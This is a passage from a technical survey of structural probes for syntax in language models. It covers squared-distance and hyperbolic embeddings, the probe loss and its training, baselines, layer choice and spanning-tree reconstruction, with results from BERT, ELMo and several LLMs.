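"The" and "yesterday" are 2 + 1 = 3 blocks apart, as they should be. But city-block distance changes when the points rotate, so a probe would have to find the right axes as well as the right subspace.

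Kádár and colleagues trained parsers to place words in space using each kind of distance. When trained only on tree distances, the parsers using city-block distance attached 90.53% of English words to the right head, compared with 90.28% for those using squared distance. The gap was much larger with one of the other training objectives, 91.79% against 86.82%. These parsers learned their word positions from annotated trees, so the results show which geometry is easier to train a parser to use, but not which one a language model learns on its own.

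### Other powers

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distance consistently worked better than ordinary distance, and asked why, and whether some other function would do better still. Squaring doesn't change the order of a set of distances, so the minimum spanning tree is the same before and after. It changes only the target in training. Coenen and colleagues therefore asked which powers make the target attainable, that is, for which *p* one can place the words so that

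‖*x* − *y*‖ᵖ = tree distance between *x* and *y*

Powers below 1 fail for any three words in a chain, because the two ends would have to be more than 2 apart even though each is only 1 from the middle. The case *p* = 1 is discussed above.

For powers between 1 and 2, take a head with *k* dependents and put the head at the origin. The dependents are then *k* vectors of length 1. Their sum has a squared length of at least 0, and writing this out shows that the inner products between different dependents average at least −1/(*k* − 1). At least one pair must therefore have a squared distance of no more than

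2 + 2/(*k* − 1)

So the more dependents there are, the closer some two of them have to be. But any two dependents are 2 steps apart in the tree, which requires a squared distance of 2 raised to the power 2/*p*. For any *p* below 2 this is more than 2, so a head with enough dependents makes it impossible:

| Power *p* | Squared distance required between dependents | Fewest dependents that make it impossible |
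|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2.52 | 5 |
| 1.9 | 2.07 | 28 |
| 2 | 2 | no limit |

No normal sentence has a word with 28 dependents, so the argument doesn't sharply separate 1.9 from 2 for real text, though trees of other shapes might separate them.

Every power above 2 also works, because the mathematician Isaac Schoenberg proved in 1937 that any set of distances that can be embedded with one power can also be embedded with every higher power. But Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the points for powers above 2. The distances also bunch together. With *p* = 4, words joined by an edge are 1 apart, words two steps apart are 1.19 apart, and the two articles, which are four steps apart in the tree, are only 1.41 apart.

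Two is therefore the lowest power that works for every tree. This explains why a probe trained on squared distances has a reachable target, but not why the representations of a network trained only to predict words would come close to it.

### Random steps are enough

Coenen and colleagues show that giving each edge a random direction works nearly as well as reserving a separate direction for it, and requires no planning across the whole sentence. In their random-branch embedding, the root is at the origin and each other word is at its head's position plus a random vector. The vector has *d* coordinates, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. When *d* is large, such a vector is almost certain to have a length close to 1, and any two are almost perpendicular.

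Two words *m* edges apart then differ by *m* random vectors, added or subtracted. Their squared distance averages *m*, with a standard deviation of *m*√(2/*d*). (The paper prints a different formula, but this one follows from the paper's definition.) In 768 dimensions, the squared distance between the two articles would be 4 ± 0.2. In 64 dimensions, it would be 4 ± 0.7, and the squared length of an edge would be 1 ± 0.18. That is usually still accurate enough to rebuild the tree.

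Placing a word requires only the position of its head and a vector of its own. A network could do this gradually, moving each word a little closer at every layer to its head's position plus that vector, without coordinating the vectors' directions. This makes squared distance a more plausible outcome of training, but it shows only what is mathematically possible, not how BERT computes its activations. The argument also assumes that the vectors for different edges are unrelated, which is not true in real models.

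### Hyperbolic space

Another option is to keep the tree but embed it in hyperbolic space, which curves like the middle of a saddle at every point. Volume there grows exponentially with distance from the centre, just as the number of nodes in a branching tree grows exponentially with depth. In flat space, volume grows only as a power of the distance.

Chen and colleagues used the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space in which every point lies less than 1 from the centre but distances stretch towards the edge. A point at radius *r* has a hyperbolic distance of 2 artanh *r* from the centre, which is 1.1 for *r* = 0.5 and 5.3 for *r* = 0.99. The shortest route between two points near the edge bends inwards, much as the path between two leaves of a tree goes up through a shared ancestor, so even unsquared distances can nearly match those in a tree. If "dog", "cat" and "yesterday" are spread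 evenly around "chased" at a hyperbolic distance of 5, they are 9.7 from one another, while the tree distance is 10. In a flat plane they would be 8.7 apart. As the edges get longer, the ratio of hyperbolic distance to tree distance approaches 1.

The hyperbolic probe first applies a linear map to 64 dimensions, then bends the result into the ball and applies a second matrix there. Chen and colleagues trained it so that the *squared* hyperbolic distance matched the tree distance. On the Penn Treebank, it compared with the ordinary, Euclidean probe as follows:

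| Input to the probe | UUAS, Euclidean | UUAS, hyperbolic | Root correct, Euclidean | Root correct, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 25.8 | 54.3% | 53.5% |
| Word order only | 48.9 | 45.7 | 2.9% | 4.5% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 79.8 | 86.5% | 88.4% |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 | 83.7 | 88.0% | 91.3% |
| Larger BERT, layer 16 | 81.7 | 85.9 | 90.1% | 91.7% |

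The hyperbolic probe's advantage was larger for long sentences and for relations that tend to span many words. Chen and colleagues suggest that Euclidean probes underestimate BERT's syntax because flat space has trouble representing trees. That is true of ordinary distance, but both probes use squared distance. In 64 dimensions, squared Euclidean distance can represent any tree of up to 65 words exactly, so this limitation can't explain the advantage for most sentences. A likelier explanation is that hyperbolic distance depends on where two points lie as well as on the difference between them, so the same kind of linear map can fit different patterns.

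The depth results call for more caution. Bending a vector *v* into the ball puts it at a hyperbolic distance of exactly 2‖*v*‖ from the centre, and the probe's two matrices, *P* and *Q*, combine into a single matrix *QP*. The predicted depth for an activation *h* is therefore 4‖*QPh*‖², which is the squared length of a linearly mapped activation, just as in the Euclidean depth probe. A Euclidean probe can compute anything the hyperbolic depth probe can, yet the hyperbolic one found 3.3 percentage points more roots on the smaller BERT. That gain has to come from the training procedure or the lower number of dimensions, and some of the gain in UUAS may have the same source. Curvature seems to matter for distances, though. When Chen and colleagues gradually flattened the space, the scores converged on those of the Euclidean probe.

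They also argue that their probe is not simply a better parser, since it gains nothing on the first two inputs in the table, which contain no syntax. But when they added a small recurrent network to both probes so that they could learn to combine words, the hyperbolic version scored 74.1 on the context-free vectors and the Euclidean version 68.4. So hyperbolic geometry can help a probe that can learn syntax. On the first layer of ELMo, the same addition left the two almost level, at 87.4 and 87.8.

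The hyperbolic probe's gain of three or four points of UUAS is useful for extracting trees, and the probe has fewer parameters than a full-sized Euclidean one. The choice of training objective can matter more, however, since Hall Maudslay and colleagues got a larger gain in English by training a linear map on edges, though they used a different BERT. The hyperbolic result is less useful as a description of BERT, because a good Euclidean fit supports a definite picture of perpendicular steps and the hyperbolic fit has no equally simple counterpart. Chen and colleagues say they can't conclude that BERT's syntax is hyperbolic.

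### How real embeddings differ

Coenen and colleagues applied the structural probe to the larger BERT on sentences from the Penn Treebank and drew the resulting points in two dimensions. The drawings looked much like an exact squared-distance embedding or a random-branch embedding of the same tree, and unlike randomly scattered points. They differed from the tree embeddings in regular ways. For example, prepositions lay unexpectedly close to the words they related to.

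The clearest difference is that edge lengths vary by relation, with average squared lengths from about 1.2 to 2.5. Edges for adverbial clauses are among the shortest, and those for fixed multiword expressions and loosely attached clauses are among the longest.

The geometry can also hold a tree whose edges have unequal lengths. If each edge has a weight *w* and the step along it has length √*w*, the same proof shows that the squared distance between two words equals the sum of the weights along the path. For example, if the squared distance is 1.2 between "The" and "dog" and 2 between "dog" and "chased", it should be 3.2 between "The" and "chased". The minimum spanning tree would still be correct, because two words without an edge between them are always farther apart than the words joined by any single edge on their path. To test whether BERT holds a weighted tree or the probe merely fits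 some relations badly, one could check whether the squared distances between words several edges apart equal the sums of the squared edge lengths along their paths, as they should in a weighted tree.

Edge length also varies within one type of relation. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* compares the distance between an embedded subject and its verb in questions such as these:

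- What did she see him eat?
- What did she think he ate?
- What did she expect him to eat?

The subject and the verb are one step apart in all three trees. Yet in all 13 language models tested, at most layers, the measured distance was shorter in the second question than in the first, and longer in the third than in the first, typically by 0.1 to 0.3. The extra "to" might explain the longer distance, but it can't explain the shorter one, since the subject and verb are adjacent in both "he ate" and "him eat". The paper's preferred explanation, presented as only one possibility, comes from a theory of Noam Chomsky's in which the grammar completes a sentence in units called phases, and words inside the same phase belong more closely together. Another possible explanation, at least for this comparison, is the bond between a subject and a verb with tense.

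An exact embedding should also represent an edge equally well wherever it is in the sentence. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* finds that the probe's accuracy depends on an edge's position. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", putting three words between the subject and verb lowered accuracy on that edge by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell with depth in the tree. For heads ten levels below the root, the trained probe did no better than the distances between raw activations. Word predictability had little effect.

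Finally, the edges don't all point in different directions. In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) trained a linear map to match tree distances while making edges of the same type parallel and edges of different types perpendicular. These two aims conflict whenever a relation occurs twice in a sentence. In the example, "The" and "a" stand in the same relation to their nouns. If the step from noun to article were the same vector *u* in both cases, the articles would be at *e*₁ + *u* and *e*₂ + *u*, and their squared distance would be 2 instead of 4. That error doesn't prevent the tree from being rebuilt. In "big red dog", however, both adjectives would end up at the same point, so the spanning tree would join them to each other.

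A real probe has to compromise, but it still works fairly well. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how often two edges of the same type are more nearly parallel than two edges of different types. Their probe scored 95%, raw activations 80%, and the structural probe 74%, where chance is 50%. One would expect the structural probe to score below raw activations, since fitting squared distances pushes every pair of edges towards a right angle, including pairs that were nearly parallel in the activations.

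## Fitting the probe to activations

A squared-distance embedding gives the probe a target that vectors can match exactly. Fitting the probe means finding one linear map that brings a model's activations as close as possible to that target across thousands of sentences. Most later work uses Hewitt and Manning's 2019 procedure with one change, such as a different layer, form of map or model.

### From sentences to word vectors

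The procedure starts with sentences that already have syntax trees. Hewitt and Manning used sentences from the Penn Treebank, with dependency trees in the Stanford Dependencies scheme, a predecessor of Universal Dependencies. Parsing researchers usually train on sections 2 to 21 of the treebank's Wall Street Journal text, tune on section 22 and test on section 23.

They ran each sentence through the fixed model and kept the activations from one layer. With the smaller BERT, "The dog chased a cat yesterday" gives six vectors of 768 numbers each. They gave the language model only the text and used the tree only to train the probe.

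When the tokenizer split a word into several tokens, Hewitt and Manning averaged the tokens' activations. Another way of combining them might work better, so they regard their BERT scores as a lower bound. The treebank also splits some words, such as "doesn't" into "does" and "n't". In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) fed the models ordinary text without these splits. They matched its characters to the treebank's words and represented each word by a weighted average of the activations of the tokens that cover it.

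### The map and the loss

The probe is a matrix *B* with *k* rows and one column for each number in an activation. It turns an activation *h* into *k* linear features, and the predicted tree distance between words *i* and *j* is

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

The probe compares the two words on *k* linear features, squares each difference and adds up the squares. For the smaller BERT, *B* has 768 × 768 = 589,824 adjustable numbers if it has as many rows as columns, and 49,152 if it has 64 rows.

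Training looks for the *B* that minimises the following loss, where *s* is a sentence, |*s*| its number of words and *d*(*i*, *j*) the distance in the gold tree:

Σₛ (1/|*s*|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | *d*(*i*, *j*) − ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² |

The inner sum adds the absolute errors over all pairs of words, so this is an L1 loss. An error of 2 adds twice as much to the loss as an error of 1, whereas with squared errors it would add four times as much. Dividing by |*s*|² keeps long sentences from dominating. A twenty-word sentence has 400 ordered pairs (counting each word with itself) and the six-word example has 36, so without the division the longer sentence would count about eleven times as much.

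The absolute value is essential because, without it, increasing the predicted distances would lower the loss indefinitely. The formula in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* leaves it out.

In the example, the 15 distances add up to 31. If *B* is all zeros, every predicted distance is 0 and the loss is 2 × 31/36 = 1.72, because each pair counts in both orders. If the map puts every two words at a squared distance of 2, the errors add up to only 11 and the loss falls to 0.61. An exact embedding has a loss of 0. Equal spacing therefore removes almost two thirds of the loss, yet it contains no information about the tree. Because a low loss is hard to interpret by itself, researchers score the fitted probe on other measures.

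Hewitt and Manning minimised the loss with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, using 20 sentences per step and an initial learning rate of 0.001. After each pass through the training data, they computed the loss on the tuning sentences. If it had not reached a new low, they divided the learning rate by ten and reset the optimiser. They trained for at most 40 passes.

### The depth probe

Depth gets a matrix of its own. The predicted depth of a word is ‖*Bh*‖², the squared length of its mapped vector, and the loss is the average absolute error over the words of the sentence:

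Σₛ (1/|*s*|) Σᵢ | depth(*i*) − ‖*Bh*ᵢ‖² |

This time the divisor is |*s*| because a sentence has only one depth per word. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root.

The depth probe measures from the origin and has no constant term to correct for a shift, so the root words of all sentences, whatever they mean, have to map to points close to the origin. The distance probe does not require this of the activations.

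### Results and baselines

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo and both sizes of BERT with square matrices. They scored the rebuilt trees by UUAS, ignoring punctuation. They also computed the Spearman correlation between predicted and true distances, which is 1 when both rank the word pairs in the same order, and averaged it over sentences of 5 to 50 words. They did the same for depth.

| Input to the probe | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root correct | Depth correlation |
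|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain (no probe) | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9% | 0.27 |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Weighted average of those vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3% | 0.56 |
| Untrained contextual network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4% | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5% | 0.87 |
| Smaller BERT, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0% | 0.87 |
| Larger BERT, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4% | 0.88 |
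| Larger BERT, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1% | 0.89 |

The top four rows are baselines, and each tests a different cheap explanation for a good score.

The chain links every word to the next. In the example, its edges are The–dog, dog–chased, chased–a, a–cat and cat–yesterday. Three of these (The–dog, dog–chased and a–cat) are among the five true edges, so its UUAS is 60. Across the test set it scores 48.9, because about half of English dependencies link neighbours. A probe could reach this score on a model that encoded only word positions, so it has to do much better before its result is evidence about syntax.

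Fitting a probe to ELMo's word vectors without context tests whether word identity is enough. The probe could learn that articles attach to nouns but couldn't tell which noun, and its trees are worse than the chain. Word identity is more useful for predicting depth. The depth probe finds the root in 54.3% of sentences using these vectors, presumably because most roots are verbs. A root accuracy of 90% is therefore less impressive than a comparison with the chain's 2.9% suggests.

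The weighted average tests whether mixing in the surrounding words helps without further processing. It represents each word by an average of all the word vectors in the sentence, with weights that halve at every step away from that word. In the average for "cat", "a" and "yesterday" have half the weight of "cat", and "chased" has a quarter. This method performs only slightly better than the chain.

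The untrained network is the most demanding of the four baselines. Hewitt and Manning fed the same word vectors into a recurrent network of ELMo's size that reads the sentence in both directions, but left its weights at their random starting values. Such a network mixes information from the whole sentence into every vector, and the probe can use any of it that helps. The trees the probe produced from these vectors were mostly chains with simple deviations. Training ELMo adds 17.2 points of UUAS to this baseline. The probe was trained the same way in both cases, so its training can't account for the gain. The comparison is less direct for BERT because it has a different architecture and the table includes no untrained BERT. Researchers still dispute how much can be concluded from the scores.

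### How many dimensions the map needs

Hewitt and Manning noted "with curiosity" that UUAS stopped rising at about the same limit, 64 or 128 dimensions, for ELMo and both sizes of BERT. *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (Pal and Pawar, 2024) found the same limit on a different treebank, and later studies often fix *k* at 64 from the start.

The orthogonal probe from *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) gives a closer look at these dimensions. Any matrix is a rotation, followed by stretching or shrinking along each axis, followed by another rotation. The last rotation doesn't affect distances, so the orthogonal probe leaves it out. It just rotates the activations and multiplies each coordinate by its own scaling factor. It can represent exactly the same distances as a square *B*, but the scaling factors show which coordinates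 it uses.

They trained both kinds of probe on the larger BERT, with sentences from the English Web Treebank, a collection of online text annotated in Universal Dependencies. The scores were nearly identical, 0.842 for the orthogonal probe and 0.843 for the ordinary one on distance, and 0.858 and 0.856 on depth. Most of the scaling factors shrank to zero during training. Adding a penalty on their total size removed more:

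| Penalty | Dimensions for distance | Distance correlation | Dimensions for depth | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 189 | 0.842 | 137 | 0.858 |
| Weak | 76 | 0.835 | 26 | 0.856 |
| Medium | 21 | 0.784 | 2 | 0.832 |
| Strong | 14 | 0.746 | 1 | 0.822 |

Most of BERT's information about distance is in a few dozen dimensions, and many others add a little, so 64 is not a sharp boundary. Depth is far more compact, since the square of a single linear feature puts the words in roughly the right order.

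Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained one rotation for several tasks, with separate scaling factors for each task. One of the tasks was to predict distances in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns and verbs by how general their meanings are. With this shared rotation, the correlations for syntax fell only slightly, to 0.832 for distance and 0.852 for depth. Syntactic distance used 126 dimensions and syntactic depth used 62, with 48 in common. Neither shared any dimension with the WordNet tasks, which suggests that BERT represents syntax and word meaning largely separately.

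In BERT, distance and depth are encoded along many of the same directions, but with different weights. This helps explain why Chen and colleagues lost six points of UUAS when they used one map for both.

The orthogonal probe was also somewhat worse at memorising. When it was trained on random trees instead of the gold ones, its correlation with the random distances in the training data was 0.220, compared with 0.242 for the ordinary probe. For depth, the correlations were 0.136 and 0.206 respectively. Both probes can represent the same distances, so the difference must come from how they train.

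### Non-linear probes

Nothing guarantees that a linear map is the right tool, but a neural network with many more parameters would not be a fair comparison. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* avoids this by keeping the matrix *B* and changing only the formula for distance. Its most successful version uses a radial basis function (RBF), a bell-shaped curve:

squared distance = 2 − 2 exp(−‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²/2σ²)

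The constant σ sets the width of the curve. The experiments used the last layer of multilingual BERT and up to 12,000 sentences in each of six languages:

| Language | UUAS, linear | UUAS, RBF | Correlation, linear | Correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 0.703 | 0.692 |
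| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 0.678 | 0.684 |

UUAS rose in all six languages, and the paper concludes that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly. It points out that BERT's attention uses a formula similar to the probe's, so the model could easily read information stored in this form. But the resemblance is only approximate. It requires all the mapped vectors to have the same length, and attention uses two different matrices where the probe uses one.

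The formula gives a reason to doubt the conclusion, because the RBF distance grows steadily from 0 towards 2 as the linear probe's distance ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖² grows from zero. For any given *B*, both distances therefore put the pairs of words in the same order and give the same minimum spanning tree. The higher UUAS shows that training with the RBF distance finds a better *B*, but not that a linear map can't recover the trees.

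According to the paper, training probably improves because the RBF distance can't exceed 2 and changes less and less as words move apart, so training concentrates on words that are close in the tree. The probe has to get the edges right, but it can treat most other pairs simply as "far". This resembles what Hall Maudslay and colleagues did when they trained a linear map directly on edges. It also has a similar drawback, since the correlation with the full set of distances fell in three of the six languages.

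Pal and Pawar could not reproduce these probes because they found the paper unclear about how to calculate distances. They designed their own, which apply a non-linear function to each mapped vector before measuring distances. This can change how word pairs rank by distance, so it is a better test of whether non-linearity helps. On the last layer of the smaller BERT, their RBF probe scored 69.7 and the linear probe 66.7. On the larger BERT, the scores were 60.8 and 60.1, a gap that could easily be due to chance variation between training runs. Their printed formula needs correcting because it returns one number per word, which would put all the words on a line and make every rebuilt tree a chain. The experiments presumably applied the function to each coordinate separately.

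Together, the two studies are only modest evidence for a non-linear encoding.

### Choosing the layer

Hewitt and Manning fitted a separate probe to every layer and found clear differences between layers. The best were the seventh of 12 in the smaller BERT model and the fifteenth or sixteenth of 24 in the larger one. Limisiewicz and Mareček likewise found syntax in the middle-to-upper layers, with word meaning in lower layers and word position lower still.

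The best layer depends on the measure. In the larger BERT, layer 15 has the higher UUAS, but layer 16 is better at distances, depths and roots. Reporting only the best layer also makes cherry-picking easier, especially when a study compares several effects. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* measured how two types of embedded clause change the distance between the question word and the embedded subject. The two effects did not peak at the same layer in any of its 13 models, so the paper reports the share of layers at which an effect appears.

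A layer's score doesn't show what that layer contributed, since activations carry over much of their content from the layers below. *Derivational Probing* addresses this with a measure called the expected layer. It first fits a probe to a weighted average of the activations from layer 0 up to layer ℓ, with weights that training also chooses. It then records how much the UUAS, *S*(ℓ), improves with each added layer, and averages the layer numbers in proportion to these improvements:

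expected layer = Σ ℓ × (*S*(ℓ) − *S*(ℓ−1)) / (*S*(*L*) − *S*(0))

Here *L* is the last layer. Suppose the UUAS is 40 at layer 0 and 60, 70 and 80 at layers 1, 2 and 3. The improvements are 20, 10 and 10, so the expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 10)/40 = 1.75.

The study calculated this separately for different parts of the tree. In the example, one part would be the main verb with its direct dependents (the edges from "chased" to "dog", "cat" and "yesterday"), and the others the phrases "The dog" and "a cat". The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser. In both sizes of BERT, the small phrases had lower expected layers than the structure around the main verb, so the trees seem to form from the bottom up. In GPT-2, the phrases and the main verb's structure formed at about the same layers.

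The distance between words could also explain the order in BERT. An article is usually right next to its noun, while a verb may be several words from its object. Vigneaux and colleagues found that deeper layers of BERT are better at recovering edges between words that are far apart. They take this as support for bottom-up construction, but it could equally mean that the model links near words before distant ones, whatever their place in the tree. Comparing short and long edges within the same part of the tree would help separate the two explanations.

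*Derivational Probing* also tests whether timing affects the model's behaviour, by checking whether BERT prefers the correct verb in sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". When the smaller BERT failed, the structure around the main verb had tended to form too early. When the larger BERT failed, it had tended to form too late. The paper concludes from this that there is a best time to assemble the whole sentence. But the evidence is only 16 failures for one model and 17 for the other, out of 1,000 sentences, and the two models showed opposite patterns.

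### Which edges the probe recovers

Probe accuracy differs widely between types of relation, which an overall UUAS doesn't show. Vigneaux and colleagues fitted probes with 64 rows to five models and scored each of 42 relations separately. The probes did best on fixed multiword expressions and on passive auxiliaries, such as "was" in "was eaten". They did worst on clauses that depend on other clauses, such as "because I forgot them" in "The cookies burned because I forgot them". Adverbial clauses like this one are about as common in the data as passive auxiliaries, so frequency doesn't explain the difference.

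Three properties of a relation accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy for BERT: how far apart its words usually are in the sentence, how much that distance varies, and how diverse its head words are. The measure of diversity was a form of entropy that counts similar words as partly the same, so a relation with many similar head words scores low. Greater diversity of head words went with lower accuracy, but the diversity of dependents had no comparable effect.

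Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the result as a limit on abstraction, because a fully abstract representation of "object of" would not depend on which verbs take the objects. The limit could also lie in the probe, which has to fit all heads with one linear map. Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe at each point in each model, so the variation in scores between runs is unknown.

Syntactic relations with shorter edges are not always easier to recover. Coenen and colleagues found that adverbial clauses have some of the shortest edges and multiword expressions some of the longest, yet adverbial clauses are hard to recover and multiword expressions are easy. This can happen because the spanning tree depends only on whether a true edge is shorter than the alternatives.

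### Larger and newer models

Most current language models, like GPT-2, are decoder-only and read from left to right. The activation of "The" is therefore the same in every sentence that begins with it, so all the information about where the word belongs in the tree must come from the activations of later words.

Structural probes still recover a good deal of syntax from these models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* covers the widest range, 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen families. It standardised the activations and trained 64-row probe matrices on the English Web Treebank. At each model's best layer, UUAS was 56 to 67 and the distance correlation was 0.65 to 0.76. Scores levelled off in the middle layers and then declined.

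These figures are lower than the 0.84 that Limisiewicz and Mareček measured for the larger BERT on the same treebank. Processing text from left to right may be part of the reason, but Eisape and colleagues found that the largest GPT-2 matched the smaller BERT. Differences in training and in how the activations were prepared could also contribute, so the figures don't show that larger models represent syntax less well.

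*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* applied the probe of Diego-Simón and colleagues, which fits the directions of edges as well as distances, to Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. The problem was less severe in the larger BERT. Most edges in the training data link neighbouring words, which the study suggests biases the probe towards linking adjacent words.

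Extra training can also change a probe's scores. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes a way to add information from parse trees to an existing model. It probes versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B using 3,000 trees from the Penn Treebank. The added syntax raised UUAS mainly in the lower and upper layers, possibly because the middle layers already held most of what the probe can read.

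All of these models are well behind the leading systems of October 2026. The largest has 27 billion parameters, and the newest families date from 2025. The 13 models in the widest comparison are base models, which have not had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Outside researchers cannot probe most leading systems because the developers do not give them access to the activations. Computing power is not the obstacle, since fitting and evaluating the probes for all 13 models took less than two hours on a single graphics processor.

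## Rebuilding the tree from the quantities

For each sentence, the fitted probes return a table of distances between words and a list of word depths. If the distances were exact, the edges would be the pairs of words at distance 1, but measured distances contain errors, so the reconstruction rule needs another way to find the edges. For a full dependency tree, the rule must also identify the head and relation type of each edge.

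### Finding the edges

The table below gives invented distances for "The dog chased a cat yesterday", of the sort a fairly good probe might return.

| | dog | chased | a | cat | yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| **dog** | | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| **chased** | | | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| **a** | | | | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| **cat** | | | | | 1.8 |

Accepting every pair below a fixed cutoff works only if the cutoff suits the scale of the distances. A cutoff of 1.5 works here because only the five true edges fall below it. If every distance were 20% larger, dog–chased (1.56) and chased–yesterday (1.68) would exceed the cutoff, and the sentence would split into three disconnected pieces. If every distance were 20% smaller, chased–a (1.36) and cat–yesterday (1.44) would also fall below it, and the edges would form loops.

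The minimum spanning tree has neither problem. It always joins all the words without a loop, and multiplying every distance by the same number doesn't change it. One way to find it is Prim's algorithm, which starts from any word and repeatedly adds the outside word that is closest to some word already in the tree. Starting from "chased", it runs as follows:

| Step | Word added | Joined to | Distance | Next best choice |
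|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | chased | 1.1 | dog to chased, 1.3 |
| 2 | a | cat | 0.7 | dog to chased, 1.3 |
| 3 | dog | chased | 1.3 | yesterday to chased, 1.4 |
| 4 | The | dog | 0.8 | yesterday to chased, 1.4 |
| 5 | yesterday | chased | 1.4 | yesterday to cat, 1.8 |

All five edges are correct, so the UUAS is 100. Hall Maudslay and colleagues use Prim's algorithm, while *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* uses Kruskal's, which goes through all pairs from shortest to longest and skips any that would close a loop. The two algorithms give the same tree unless some distances are tied.

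If two of the numbers change, so that "yesterday" is 1.5 from "chased" and 1.2 from "cat", the tree gets one edge wrong. After "cat" and "a" have joined, the closest outside word is "yesterday", which attaches to "cat" instead of "chased". "Dog" and "The" then join as before, and the UUAS falls to 4 out of 5, or 80.

The size of an error is a poor predictor of whether it changes the tree. The largest error in the table, in the distance between the two articles (2.9 instead of 4), has no effect. The spanning tree is correct exactly when the distance between every two words without an edge is greater than the length of each edge on the path between them in the true tree. In the six-word example, this condition requires 26 of the 105 possible comparisons among the 15 distances. The changed table fails only one, because cat–yesterday (1.2) is shorter than chased–yesterday (1.5).

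Ignoring the other comparisons also discards evidence. In the changed table, "yesterday" is still 2.2 from "dog" and 3.2 from "The". These values are closer to the 2 and 3 expected at its true place below "chased" than to the 3 and 4 expected below "cat". The absolute errors over all 15 distances sum to 5.7 for the true tree and 6.1 for the one with the wrong edge. Choosing the tree with the best overall fit would therefore favor the true tree over the one Prim's algorithm returns. The best-fitting tree is harder to find, though, because a twenty-word sentence has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible trees, too many to check. Finding the spanning tree takes on the order of *n*² steps for *n* words.

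### Which end is the head

Distances don't show which end of an edge is the head, so Hewitt and Manning treat the deeper word of each linked pair as the dependent. This rule gives every edge the correct direction if, for example, the depth probe returns 0.2 for "chased", 0.9 for "cat", 1.1 for "dog", 1.3 for "yesterday", 1.7 for "a" and 1.9 for "The".

A second matrix produces the depths, so they may not agree with the distances. If the predicted depth of "a" were 0.8 instead of 1.7, "a" would be slightly shallower than "cat" and would become its head. "Cat" would then have two heads, "chased" and "a", and "a" would have none. The edges would still be correct, but the result would not be a dependency tree.

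One remedy is to use depth only to find the root, then point every edge of the spanning tree away from it. This always gives a proper tree, and in the example it gives the right one, because "chased" is still the shallowest word. Choosing the wrong root reverses only the edges on the path between it and the true root. If "dog" were chosen, "dog" and "chased" would have the wrong heads, and the other four words would be unaffected.

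*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* uses the depths of all the words. For every pair, it gives the arrow from the shallower word to the deeper one a weight of minus their distance, and rules out the opposite arrow with a weight of minus infinity. An artificial root points only to the shallowest word. The Chu-Liu-Edmonds algorithm then finds the directed tree with the greatest total weight. This algorithm normally picks the best incoming arrow for each word and then repairs any loops, but no loops can arise here because every arrow leads to a deeper word. The procedure therefore attaches each word to the nearest shallower word.

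Under this rule, wrong depths can introduce errors even when the distances are right, and good depths can repair errors in the distances. With the wrong depth of 0.8 for "a" and the original distances, only "chased" is shallower than "a", so "a" attaches to it, at a distance of 1.7. "Cat" then attaches to "a", which is closer than "chased". Two of the six words now have the wrong head, and one undirected edge has changed, although linguists who treat the article as the head of "a cat" would accept this tree. In the table where "yesterday" is too close to "cat", depths of 0.9 for "yesterday" and 1.3 for "cat" fix the error, because "yesterday" cannot depend on a deeper word and so attaches to "chased" again.

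On multilingual BERT, the method attached at least 79% of words to the right head in some languages, but only about half in Turkish and Chinese. The amount of training data is not the main reason for this gap. Turkish and Chinese have some of the smallest treebanks in the study, but cutting all 13 treebanks to the size of the smallest made little difference on average.

One objection is that combining two trained probes makes the method too powerful to count as a probe. The paper responds that the probes are trained separately and neither is optimised for the combined tree's score. This seems fair, but it means that a low score can have several causes. Even when the distances and depths are each mostly right, they can combine into a poor tree.

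### Difference vectors and relation types

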